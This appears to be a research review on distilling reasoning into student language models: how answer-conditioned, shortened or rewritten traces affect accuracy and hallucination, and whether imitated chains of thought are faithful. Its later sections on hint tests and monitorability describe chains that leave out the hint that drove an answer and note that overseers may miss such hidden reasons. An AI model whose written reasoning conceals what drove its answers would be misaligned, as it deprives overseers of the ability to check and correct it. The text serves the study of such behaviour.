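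*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined two such methods in coding, science, tool use and maths, and found that the reported gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems and came largely from overfitting or from reasoning habits the model already had. Seeing the solution doesn't necessarily make a model a better guide. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), researchers started from about 150 points where an attempt had gone wrong and let either the student or a copy that had seen the solution choose how to continue. Letting the informed copy choose raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but made no reliable difference at 4 or 8 billion. Some methods that show the teacher the answer do help, usually by limiting how the teacher uses it.

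### Facts the student doesn't know

A demonstration can also rely on facts that the student has never learned. In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave the example of a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. According to the news site The Decoder, he argued that a model that has never seen the answer, *Solo*, learns from this example to answer even when it doesn't know. He predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would make things up more often. Gao had similarly argued in 2021 that a model imitating a better-informed person guesses the missing information and then acts with that person's confidence.

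In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with Google's PaLM 2. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in many attempts. The model learned unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm until it had learned them. But after 50 passes through a set of only unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known well was 56%, compared with 96% when training stopped early. When half the facts were unknown, replacing their answers with "I don't know" prevented the decline in accuracy on the questions the model answered.

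Those losses could come from a habit of guessing or from new facts interfering with old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared these explanations by teaching a model which countries various invented places belong to. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes for names. The model knew none of them, so both kinds should have encouraged guessing equally. After training on a million new facts, the model's accuracy on familiar facts fell by 39 points with the realistic names, but by no more than 4 points with the codes. The damage therefore came mainly from interference between similar names.

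This is good evidence about why models forget, but Schulman was also concerned with questions whose answers a model never knew. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *Stick to What You Know*. They divided the answers in a general training set into claims and checked which Qwen3-4B-Base could recall. They made three versions of the data with different shares of known claims. Each version had the same questions, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people.

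| Known claims in training | Refusals | Share of claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The model trained only on known claims refused far more often, even though all three models had seen the same number of refusals. This supports Schulman's account, since the other two had learned to answer questions beyond their knowledge. But the cautious model also gave fewer correct facts in total, and reducing the share of known claims from half to none made little difference to accuracy. Training on unfamiliar facts may therefore cause models both to guess and to forget. The comparison used one model and one dataset, and the answers with fewer known claims were also shorter.

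### How to test human solutions

Lee and colleagues compared only chains written by models, so their results don't show whether solutions people write up after finding the answer do the same harm. The results with neutral instructions suggest that knowing the answer may do little harm by itself. An expert who solved the problem has also derived the answer at least once. But the Nvidia volunteers tended to state a conclusion and then support it, much like the most harmful of the answer-conditioned chains.

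Researchers could settle the question by asking the same skilled people to produce solutions in three ways: thinking aloud while solving a problem, writing up a solution afterwards, or justifying an answer they were given at the start. Each person would see a problem only once, and the researchers would keep only problems with a correct solution of every kind. They would then train a copy of the same student on each set. If the students trained on write-ups and justifications both did much worse than the one trained on think-aloud solutions, the likely cause would be that the demonstrators knew the answer while writing. If only the student trained on justifications did worse, ordinary human solutions would not have this problem.

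The student would need to be good at such problems already, unlike the one in the Nvidia experiment, whose accuracy was too low to fall much. A few hundred problems might be enough, since Lee and colleagues used 348 and found a 7.3-point penalty for one model. A model could also reword all three sets in the same style to rule out an effect of wording.

An easier first test would use existing human solutions. Researchers could find those that state the answer early, delete that line, and train one student on the original solutions and another on the edited ones. A large improvement, like the one from 64.2% to 88.8%, would suggest that stating the answer early in human solutions does the same kind of damage.

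## Which parts of a demonstration can be cut without harm?

In the *Mind the Gap* experiment, deleting lines from solutions to grade-school problems made a student much less accurate. But Lee and colleagues cut thousands of characters from each chain of thought, and Qwen3-8B learned just as well from what remained.

Such studies remove different parts of a demonstration. Suppose someone working on the last-digit problem multiplies out 7⁵ and 7⁶, gives up on that approach, lists the last digits 7, 9, 3, 1, reaches the answer and then checks it twice. An editor could delete the list, which the answer depends on, or the second check, which only repeats the first. The editor could also delete the multiplication, which is a failed step, meaning one from an attempt the solver later dropped. Or the editor could cut the text off after a fixed number of characters, regardless of what came next.

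### Training a model to skip steps

Human experts usually learn a full procedure before they shorten it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, trained small models in a similar order on three tasks: an algebra game modelled on Blessing and Anderson's, digit-by-digit addition, and following a list of turns to find the final direction.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on full solutions, each with an instruction giving the number of steps. They then asked the model to solve the same problems in one or two fewer steps, added the shorter solutions that reached the right answer to the full ones, and trained again. They repeated this for five rounds. In the algebra game, 8% of the solutions with one step fewer were correct at first, and over 90% were correct by the end. On the other two tasks, the model couldn't shorten its solutions on request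 until the researchers gave it some shortened examples.

Finally, they trained new models on the full and short solutions together, without specifying the number of steps.

| Task | Training solutions | Problems like those in training | Harder | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra game | Full | 99.9% | 85.9% | 7.9% |
| Algebra game | Full and short | 99.8% | 90.7% | 8.1% |
| Addition | Full | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
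| Addition | Full and short | 99.2% | 14.0% | 4.8% |
| Directions | Full | 100.0% | 90.0% | 42.0% |
| Directions | Full and short | 100.0% | 89.3% | 51.8% |

The short solutions did little harm and sometimes helped with harder problems. On addition, they also cut the average number of steps on familiar problems from 2.9 to 1.5. Some of the improvement may come from extra training, because the combined sets were larger.

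Unlike the students in *Mind the Gap*, these models still saw every full solution. The short solutions also came from a model that had already learned the whole procedure. But the final models trained on full and short solutions together, so the study doesn't show whether a student needs to see the full ones first.

### Rewriting long traces in a few lines

*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) made much heavier cuts. Two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, each wrote over 280,000 traces with correct answers, mostly to maths and medical questions. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, then shortened each trace, with instructions to keep the essential steps. The shortened traces averaged 9% to 21% of the original length.

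The researchers trained four students, with 0.8 to 20 billion parameters, on the original or rewritten traces. The originals gave the highest overall accuracy for every student and both teachers. The rewritten traces made training 2 to 7.6 times faster, and the students' typical reasoning became 3 to 19 times shorter. Qwen3.5-9B's overall accuracy was 3 to 5 points lower with the rewritten traces than with the originals.

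To find out whether the rewriting preserved anything useful, the researchers also cut the Qwen teacher's original traces to the length of Ministral's versions but kept the final answers. The table shows the students' accuracy on maths.

| Student | Original traces | Rewritten by Llama | Rewritten by Ministral | Cut to the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 64.1% | 49.9% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
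| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1% | 70.2% | 68.1% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.4% | 92.1% | 89.5% | 61.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 94.6% | 88.6% | 87.8% | 45.3% |

Rewriting the traces worked far better than cutting them off at an arbitrary point. The overall averages obscure this gap because they include science and medical questions, on which Qwen3.5-9B did about as well with cut traces as with rewritten ones.

Llama-3.1-8B was the only student that did better at maths after training on rewritten traces than on the originals. After training on the originals, it reached the length limit on 6% of questions. When the teacher was gpt-oss-120B, whose traces were about half as long, training on the original traces led to maths scores 10 to 14 points higher than training on the rewritten ones.

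Weaker students also lost more accuracy when trained on Llama's rewritten traces. Maths accuracy fell by 15.6 points for the 0.8-billion-parameter student, 10.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, and a little over 5 for the other two. However, those two scored close to full marks when trained on the original traces, so even a 5-point loss roughly doubled their errors.

Mistakes in the rewriting probably explain little of the loss, since a judge model rated 98% of the rewritten traces as faithful to the originals. But the judge, gpt-oss-120B, might overlook a missing step that it could easily fill in itself, as a human expert might. Students given the original traces also trained on three to eight times as many tokens, which may explain some of their advantage.

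### Trimming words and removing steps

Rewriting a trace can remove both repetition and needed inferences. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten 5,000 fairly brief solutions under different instructions, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on each version. The model trained on the original solutions scored 67.1% on maths.

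| Instruction to Gemini | Target: 90% of the length | Target: 50% of the length |
|---|---|---|
| Delete redundant words but keep every step | 66.9% | 68.1% |
| Edit, merge or delete steps | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Keep only the key information | 61.8% | 58.0% |
| Write a new solution to a template | not reported | 49.4% |

The comparison at the 50% target isn't quite fair, because Gemini kept 76% of the text when it could only delete words and 57% when it could edit steps. But at the 90% target, it kept 93 or 94% under each of the first three instructions, and changing the steps still lowered accuracy, so the amount of text removed can't explain the loss.

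On science and general-knowledge questions, by contrast, solutions rewritten to a template raised accuracy from 35.4% to 43.4%. This is weak evidence that heavy rewriting generally helps outside maths, because results for the "key information" version varied widely, from 43.0% with one target to 22.9% with the other.

Lyu and colleagues also deleted whole steps, choosing them by how uncertain a language model was about their wording. The next table compares training on full solutions with training on solutions cut to a target of half their steps. The last column gives the length of the student's answers on maths tests, relative to the answers of the student trained on full solutions.

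| Student | Full solutions | Half the steps | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.1% | 17.7% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 31.2% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.3% | 73.3% | 87% |

The same cut lowered the scores of two students by about 35 points but Qwen2.5-7B's by only 2. Size can't be the whole reason, because Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two that lost most, is slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B. Those two had also begun to write much shorter answers, while Qwen2.5-7B mostly kept writing out its steps. This fits the idea that skipped steps do harm by teaching a student to leave out work it still needs to write.

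Numbers and symbols are especially risky to remove. In another test, the researchers deleted individual words according to how predictable they were. Protecting numbers, operators and words such as "therefore" raised maths accuracy by at least 15 points when the target was to keep half the text.

Cutting steps did less harm when the reasoning traces were long. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 27.1% on harder maths tests after training on full traces, and between 23.4% and 28.7% after training on traces with about half their steps removed. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to long traces restating the main argument so often that a student can usually find it in whatever remains. Alternatively, the small training set may have changed the student little, since students trained on the shortened traces still wrote 70 to 81% as much as before.

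About 30% of the steps in the long traces contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", compared with under 1% in the short solutions. Targeting these steps for deletion made no clear difference when the total number of deletions stayed the same.

### Traces that stop in mid-thought

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) tested cuts in demonstrations of website tasks, such as finding a customer's order. The teacher model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote about 1,000 characters of reasoning before each action. Lù and Reddy trained Qwen3.5-9B on 2,322 of the teacher's successful attempts and tested it on 381 new tasks.

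| Reasoning included in the demonstrations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Cut to 500 characters before each action | 31.0% |
| Cut to 250 characters before each action | 26.8% |
| No training | 31.0% |

Lù and Reddy suggest that cut traces taught the student to break off mid-thought, which may be worse than acting without written reasoning. The difference between no reasoning and 500 characters is only ten tasks and could be chance, but the 250-character version did worse by 26 tasks, which is stronger evidence.

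Partial reasoning can be better than none. In the maths tests by Griot and colleagues, students trained on cut traces beat students trained on answers alone in five of six comparisons. A maths answer without its trace contains no method, but a web demonstration without reasoning still shows every action and the page that prompted it. The cuts by Lee and colleagues may have done no harm because Qwen3-8B was training on its own chains, for problems it could already solve.

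Lù and Reddy also trained the student on demonstrations from the same teacher with a higher thinking budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer. This student completed 24.4% of tasks, fewer than before training. The teacher's visible traces did not get longer with the higher budget. The researchers guess that it did more of its reasoning out of view and wrote only a summary.

If they are right, the teacher skipped steps much as a human expert does. The teacher also completed fewer tasks with the higher budget, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop, because the student trained only on successes and had just 6% fewer examples. Counting how many decisions each set of traces explains would help test the guess.

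### Removing failed steps

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, argue that reasoning models learn to solve problems, not to teach, and that the attempts they abandon hinder small student models that learn from their traces. They trained three student models on 10,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces that all contained failed steps, and separately on 10,000 that contained none. The students trained on traces without failed steps were generally more accurate and gave shorter answers. This comparison is suggestive at best, because traces with failed steps may come from harder problems.

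Their method, CARD, rewrites the traces that contain failed steps and leaves the rest alone. To find failed steps, a small judge model turns each trace into a diagram of its steps and marks those that belong to abandoned attempts. The rewriter is another language model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its instructions are to remove dead ends, keep useful checks and fill in logical leaps. Reinforcement learning then trains it with the reward

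reward = clean × (0.75 × familiarity + 0.25 × answer agreement)

"Clean" is 1 if the judge finds no failed step and the text doesn't mention that it is a rewrite, and 0 otherwise. Familiarity is high when the student, which sees only the question, predicts the new text much as the rewriter does after reading the original trace. Answer agreement is high when the new trace and the original lead the student to similar predictions of the answer. These last two scores range from 0 to 1 and are relative to other rewrites of the same trace.

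The researchers applied CARD and several simpler methods to the 8,819 traces with failed steps in a set of 30,000 maths traces. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over six maths tests and two tests of other subjects.

| Treatment of the traces with failed steps | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.7% | 70.0% |
| Left unchanged | 51.8% | 56.3% |
| Dropped | 50.9% | 56.4% |
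| Replaced with DeepSeek-R1 traces without failed steps | 52.7% | 57.6% |
| Replaced with the student's own correct solutions | 51.5% | 70.5% |
| Rewritten by CARD | 54.2% | 71.1% |

CARD improved maths accuracy by 2.4 points over the unchanged traces, and by a similar amount for Llama students with 1 and 3 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gain persisted across three training runs. But clean traces from the same teacher gained only 0.9 points over the unchanged ones, so the absence of failed steps seems to account for less than half of CARD's benefit in maths. Much of the rest may come from the rewriter filling in logical leaps or using more familiar wording.

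On other subjects, the student's own solutions prevented the damage that training on the unchanged traces caused, so familiar text seems to have mattered more there than removing failed steps. But when Luo and colleagues rewrote randomly chosen traces, from a quarter of the set to all of it, the student never scored above 52.7% on other subjects, which doesn't fit this explanation. Rewriting the whole set would have included every trace with failed steps, so it's unclear why it didn't help.

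A rewriter trained for one student also helped another. A Llama student with 3 billion parameters scored 31.5% on maths with the original traces, 33.9% with traces from a rewriter trained for it, and 33.0% and 32.3% with traces from rewriters trained for two other students.

CARD's traces still contain some search, so CARD does not contradict the view that students need to see the search for a solution. In a published example, the task is to factorise 3y² − y − 24, and the rewritten solution goes through six pairs of numbers, the last of which works. The student can see how to search, without a long detour into a method that the teacher gave up.

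Luo and colleagues also stopped after supervised fine-tuning, and their largest student had 7 billion parameters. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on full searches gained much more once it went on to reinforcement learning. Failed steps could therefore lower a student's accuracy at first but help it recover from its own mistakes later.

### Why the studies disagree

The kind of cut explains much of the conflict. Deleting redundant words left Llama 3.1 8B's maths accuracy almost unchanged, while altering the steps lowered it at nearly the same length. The student's ability also matters, since losing half the steps badly hurt two students but barely affected the third, which was the best at maths. Whether an inference is needed depends on whether the student can supply it and still writes it down.

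The order of training may matter too, but there is less evidence for this. Fading, the gradual removal of steps, helps human learners, and the models that learned to skip steps had full solutions to learn from. No study covered here gave two learners the same full and shortened demonstrations in opposite orders.

An experiment could test all three factors together. Researchers would make four shortened versions of one set of long traces, removing the same number of tokens from each. They would cut repetition from the first version, failed steps from the second, needed inferences from the third, and everything after a fixed point from the fourth. They would then train a weak and a strong student on each version. Some copies of each student would be trained on the full traces first and the shortened ones second, and others in the reverse order.

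Both orders use the same text and the same amount of training, so comparing them would show whether a student should learn the full method before the short one. But students tend to imitate whatever they saw last, which would give the reverse order an advantage. The researchers should therefore also test every copy with an instruction to write out all its steps. If the copies then performed equally well, the order would have changed only how much they wrote. Testing them again after reinforcement learning would show whether the failed steps had any delayed benefit.

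## Does an imitated chain of thought show how the learner reached its answer?

A student trained on full solutions might answer the last-digit problem by writing that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat as 7, 9, 3, 1, that 2026 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, and that the answer is therefore the second entry, 9. But suppose the student actually got the 9 by raising 7 to the power of the remainder, which gives 7² = 49. Every written step is correct and convincing, and the teacher would have written the same words, but the last step doesn't describe how the student got the 9.

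Faithfulness is the degree to which a written chain of thought reflects what determined the model's answer. This student's chain is correct, plausible and close to the teacher's, but it isn't faithful. The mismatch might appear only on a problem where that shortcut fails, such as 2^2028, where the student might list the right digits and then answer 1. A chain can also be faithful but wrong, if the model made the mistake it wrote down and its answer followed from that mistake.

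### Why imitation could push either way

Fine-tuning makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's words, regardless of how it predicts them. If the student can guess the answer from the question alone, fine-tuning does little to make it use the steps it has just written. Omitted steps add to the problem, because a student trained on a one-line solution has to get the result by some means it never writes down.

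Training on complete demonstrations could also have the opposite effect, teaching a student to rely on its written steps more than it did before. In such text, the easiest way to predict the next number is usually to work from the numbers just above it.

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer. This favours useful chains of thought on problems the model can't solve without one. On other problems, the reward doesn't depend on whether the model used the chain to reach its answer.

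### How researchers test a chain

Most tests change something and see whether the answer changes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, list four changes that earlier researchers made to the chain itself: cutting it short, inserting a mistake, rewording it and adding filler. The table shows invented results for cutting the chain short, with two models that wrote the same solution to the last-digit problem. At each cut, the researcher makes the model answer immediately and records the probability it gives to 9.

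| Text available to the model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Question and the list 7, 9, 3, 1 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| The same, plus the cycle length 4 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| The same, plus the remainder 2 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Model A needed the chain, while Model B had reached 9 before writing anything. But a student that calculates 7² without writing it down could produce Model A's numbers, because it also needs the remainder. Changing the remainder to 3 wouldn't expose this student, since 7³ = 343 ends in 3 and the third entry in the list is also 3. Changing the second entry from 9 to 8 would, because a student that reads its answer off the list would then answer 8, while one that calculates 7² would still answer 9. This test isn't conclusive either, since a capable model might notice the planted mistake and correct it.

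Another test adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 3". If the model answers 9 without the hint and 3 with it, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain would mention it. In an unfaithful chain, the model might instead claim that 2026 leaves remainder 3 and read off the third entry. Cutting that chain short could show that it influenced the answer, but not that it left out the hint.

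The results of hint tests depend heavily on how the hints are written and how acknowledgment is defined. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints that influenced it 74.8% of the time, compared with 39% in an earlier study, probably in part because the hints were more explicit and the definition of acknowledgment was looser.

### Direct tests on distilled students

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues applied both kinds of test to three students distilled from DeepSeek-R1, two models trained with reinforcement learning, and three ordinary instruction-tuned models. The questions were multiple-choice and covered common sense, law-school admissions tests and science.

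The distilled students changed their initial answer after writing a chain of thought in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for the models trained with reinforcement learning and 25% for the instruction-tuned ones. The probability of the final answer often jumped near the end of a student's chain. By this measure, the chains that students produced through imitation still influenced their answers.

Some of this dependence may come from losing the ability to answer directly. On a five-option test of common sense, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 86% with a chain of thought and 19%, about chance, without one. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model of the same size, scored 87% without a chain. The questions evidently don't require long reasoning, so distillation may have trained the student to answer only after a lot of text.

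In the hint test, the researchers suggested an answer either as a professor's opinion or in a block of data before the question. The scores below are the share of hint-driven answer changes in which the chain named the hint as a reason, adjusted for changes expected by chance. Each cell lists the score for the common-sense test first, then the score for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Main training | Professor's opinion | Answer in the data block |
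|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.02, 0.11 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 0.33, 0.43 | 0.41, 0.17 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 0.34, 0.51 | 0.07, 0.00 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 0.42, 0.46 | 0.02, 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.68, 0.44 |
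| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 0.42, 0.41 | 0.72, 0.33 |

The distilled students acknowledged the professor about as often as the models trained with reinforcement learning, and far more often than the instruction-tuned ones. On this evidence, copying a reasoning model's chains doesn't make a student less likely to acknowledge hints, and may well make it more likely. But the two smaller students almost never mentioned the data block, and the 32-billion-parameter student mentioned it less often than the two other reasoning models of its size.

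Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that a chain of thought can influence a model's answer whether or not it acknowledges the hint behind that answer. In the two smaller students, chains that never mentioned the hint still often moved the model step by step towards the suggested answer. The models trained with reinforcement learning tended to be confident in the suggested answer from the start, even when their chains later acknowledged the hint.

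Other evidence suggests that students use what they write. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues suppressed the reasoning of three R1-distilled models, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by about 10%, compared with about 5% for R1. Altering the models' internal representation of key words in the chain could also change the answer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compared the attention of a Llama student and its teacher on the same 128 traces and found that the two models agreed more closely after distillation on which sentences mattered.

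Only the last of these comparisons follows one model through training, and it measures attention, not whether the answer depended on those sentences. The students were not trained from the instruction-tuned models in the table. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B from the base Llama 3.1 8B, using about 800,000 samples and no reinforcement learning.

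### Better answers with less accurate steps

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, compared one student model before and after distillation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on solutions to medical exam questions written by DeepSeek-V3.2, then tested it on 1,273 new questions. They gave a judge model, Kimi-K2.6, one step at a time, along with the question and the correct answer, to check for factual errors. They told it to ignore tone and confidence. The error rates exclude steps for which its verdict was uncertain.

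| Measure | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 72.9% | 76.3% | not reported |
| Accuracy of the most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | not reported |
| Steps with a factual error, according to the judge | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps with a factual error, according to a clinician (150 steps in all) | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

The student gave more correct answers but also made more false statements. Keeping only chains with correct answers doesn't solve the problem. On questions the student answered correctly both before and after training, the error rate in its chains still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

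The answers could improve because there were only a few options to choose from. When the most common of 64 answers was counted as the student's choice, distillation corrected 159 questions and turned 40 right answers wrong. In 123 of the 159, the right option had already been the student's second most common answer, so a small shift was enough. That shift doesn't ensure that the many claims in a chain are correct. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like the teacher without the medical knowledge to get each claim right, much as a model trained on unfamiliar facts may learn to guess.

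The absolute rates depend on the judge. With a smaller judge, GLM-4-32B, the error rate was 9.7% before and 17.3% after, though most steps received no rating. The error rate rose with every judge, and it also rose when the judge couldn't see the correct answer. The increase was smaller for larger students, at about 6 points for a student with 14 billion parameters and 8 points for one with 32 billion.

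The effect didn't appear in every case. Mistral-7B, a much weaker student, improved in both accuracy and factual reliability, perhaps because it had more to gain from the teacher's knowledge. The error rate also didn't rise on a multiple-choice science test where the reasoning was short and closely tied to the answer.

Jiang and colleagues point out that a chain can be factually accurate without being faithful. They also cut the chains short to find out when the student settled on its answer. Before it wrote anything, the student gave its eventual answer a probability of 0.75 on average before distillation and 0.64 after it. The lowest probability along the way fell from 0.69 to 0.49. The distilled student therefore settled on its answer later, which is good evidence, at least for this student, against the simplest version of the worry, that the chain justifies a choice already made. It doesn't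 show that the false claims themselves shaped the answers.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) gives a cleaner example of a chain that is wrong but may be faithful. A student had to look up numbers in tables it was meant to have memorised, using each result for the next lookup. It always followed the format, but it got most of the lookups wrong, for example giving 0135 where the table had 8135. A reader who saw only the format would think the student had learned the task.

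### Copying the length of a teacher's reasoning

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, asked whether student models learn which problems need more reasoning. Earlier researchers had found that reasoning models write longer chains of thought on problems that take people longer to solve. Hu and colleagues compared the length of each model's chains with human response times on arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems.

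| Models | Average correlation with human response times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Six instruction-tuned models from the same families as the students | 0.53 |
| Six students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.34 |

The students wrote about as much as the teacher overall but spread it differently across problems. Within each type of task, their chain lengths correlated with the teacher's at 0.32 on average, slightly lower than the 0.39 for the instruction-tuned models. Hu and colleagues conclude that distillation multiplies a model's output length by about 2.44, however hard the problem is.

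That conclusion goes beyond the data. The 2.44 comes from comparing average tokens per unit of accuracy in six pairs of models, so it can't show that each student lengthened every chain by the same factor. Most of the instruction-tuned models are also not the students' exact starting points, so the lower correlation may not all come from distillation. *ReJump* (2025), which measured resemblance by how models move between steps, got a different result. Distilled models were mostly closer to their teachers than to the models they were built from.

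Neither study measures faithfulness. A student could write far too much about an easy problem and still take its answer from the few lines that matter, but the mismatch makes it more likely that many lines have no effect. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found that even in leading models, only a small subset of the written steps influenced the answer, and these were often mixed in with steps that had no effect.

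### Correct answers with invalid chains

Puduppully and colleagues trained models on correct traces of artificial word problems, which allow a stricter check because a program can compare every step with the problem. On new problems with 15 operations, the most in the models' training data, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% with 20 operations and 31.6% with 23.

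About half of the invalid traces on the hardest problems had no visible fault in their grammar or arithmetic. Most of these used the wrong quantity at some step. In a problem about animals in a marsh, for example, a step might add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands in each manatee. If both numbers are 21, the sum is still right.

The study measures validity, and its authors say explicitly that it does not measure faithfulness. If the model really did use the number of manatees, the invalid trace accurately records a faulty calculation. A valid trace could be a recitation that had no effect on the answer. The study does show that readers can't assume a correct answer has a sound derivation, particularly on problems harder than those in training. In *Beyond Semantics*, models trained on search records from the wrong maze solved mazes without producing a single valid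 trace.

Puduppully and colleagues also tested whether an efficient chain is a sign of planning. Their models normally calculated only the quantities the question required, but so did the traces they were trained on. When they trained a model on traces that calculated everything, only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. They then kept the text of some problems but asked the original model for a different quantity. It sometimes still worked towards the quantity in the original question. An orderly chain may therefore reflect the order of the demonstrations more than any plan for the problem.

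### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

One might expect a model that learned by practising to depend on its reasoning more than one that learned by copying. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that this isn't always so. They turned the truncation test into a score:

causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

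pₖ is the probability of the model's answer after the first k of the chain's T tokens, and p_T is its probability after the whole chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. Model B in the earlier table would score close to 0, because the probability of its answer hardly changes.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on 40 tasks. Accuracy improved, but the causal importance of the chain of thought fell on 19 of the tasks. On many tasks, the model didn't need a chain. Where the chain had little influence on the answer after training and gave a reader few useful clues, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

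The researchers then took eight tasks on which causal importance had ended near 0. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the same model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, which they had prompted to explain its steps as if teaching. Causal importance ended at about 0.05 without traces, between 0.18 and 0.28 with 2 or 8 traces, and at about 0.4 with 64 or 512. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

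Yu and colleagues' comparison is the strongest evidence that imitation can make a chain matter more to the answer, because it starts from one model and changes only the traces. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning raised its faithfulness. But Yu and colleagues measured the chain's influence on the answer and planted no hints, so their students might still have left out an important reason for an answer. Their traces also came from a teacher that was trying to be clear, unlike many of the traces developers use.

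Reinforcement learning can also make a student's chains more informative after distillation. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) planted hints and had another model judge from the chains which answers the hints had affected. Their score multiplies the share of affected answers that this model correctly identifies by the share of unaffected ones it correctly identifies, so 75% accuracy on both gives 0.56. A 1.5-billion-parameter student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 peaked at 0.42 after reinforcement learning on maths, code and science. It reached 0.57 when they added a stage of training on following precise instructions.

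The benefit depended on the data, and training on science alone made Qwen3-4B's chains less informative on several tests. The gains coincided with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, but did not come from answers depending more on the chain. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on models that process both images and text often reduced the share of responses whose reasoning was both correct and consistent with the answer.

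### What an overseer can learn from a student's chain

Reading a distilled student's chain of thought can help catch mistakes, because these students often do rely on what they write. But neither the answer nor the tone is a good guide to whether the steps are true. In the medical study, cautiously worded steps were more likely to be wrong, both before and after distillation. Yet the error rate rose by 20 points after distillation, while the amount of cautious wording barely changed. A reader who trusted the student's confident statements would therefore have accepted many more false ones.

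Omitted steps are harder to check. If a student writes "the last digits repeat every 4" without listing the digits, the overseer can verify the 4 but can't see how the student got it, or whether the same method will fail on the next problem. Making the student write the list afterwards doesn't help much, because the student may produce a justification that played no part in reaching the answer. This is a particular concern for students trained on answer-conditioned chains, which Lee and colleagues found often state the answer early.

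Bad intent is harder to detect, because the overseer has to find in the chain a reason that the demonstrations may never have stated. The hint tests are only a rough stand-in for this, but in them an overseer who relied on the two smaller students' chains would have missed nearly every case in which the data block changed the answer. A suspicious motive in a chain is worth investigating, but its absence is little evidence that the student has none. The overseer can rely more on the chain when the task is too hard for the student to do without writing, since the student then has to work out its plan in the text. Developers can check whether a task is that hard by having the student attempt it without a chain.

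Later training can remove the chain of thought as evidence. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry answers without separate reasoning. The models often stopped writing usable chains but still gave plausible answers, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could miss the change. Excluding the missing reasoning from the training loss prevented much of the damage.

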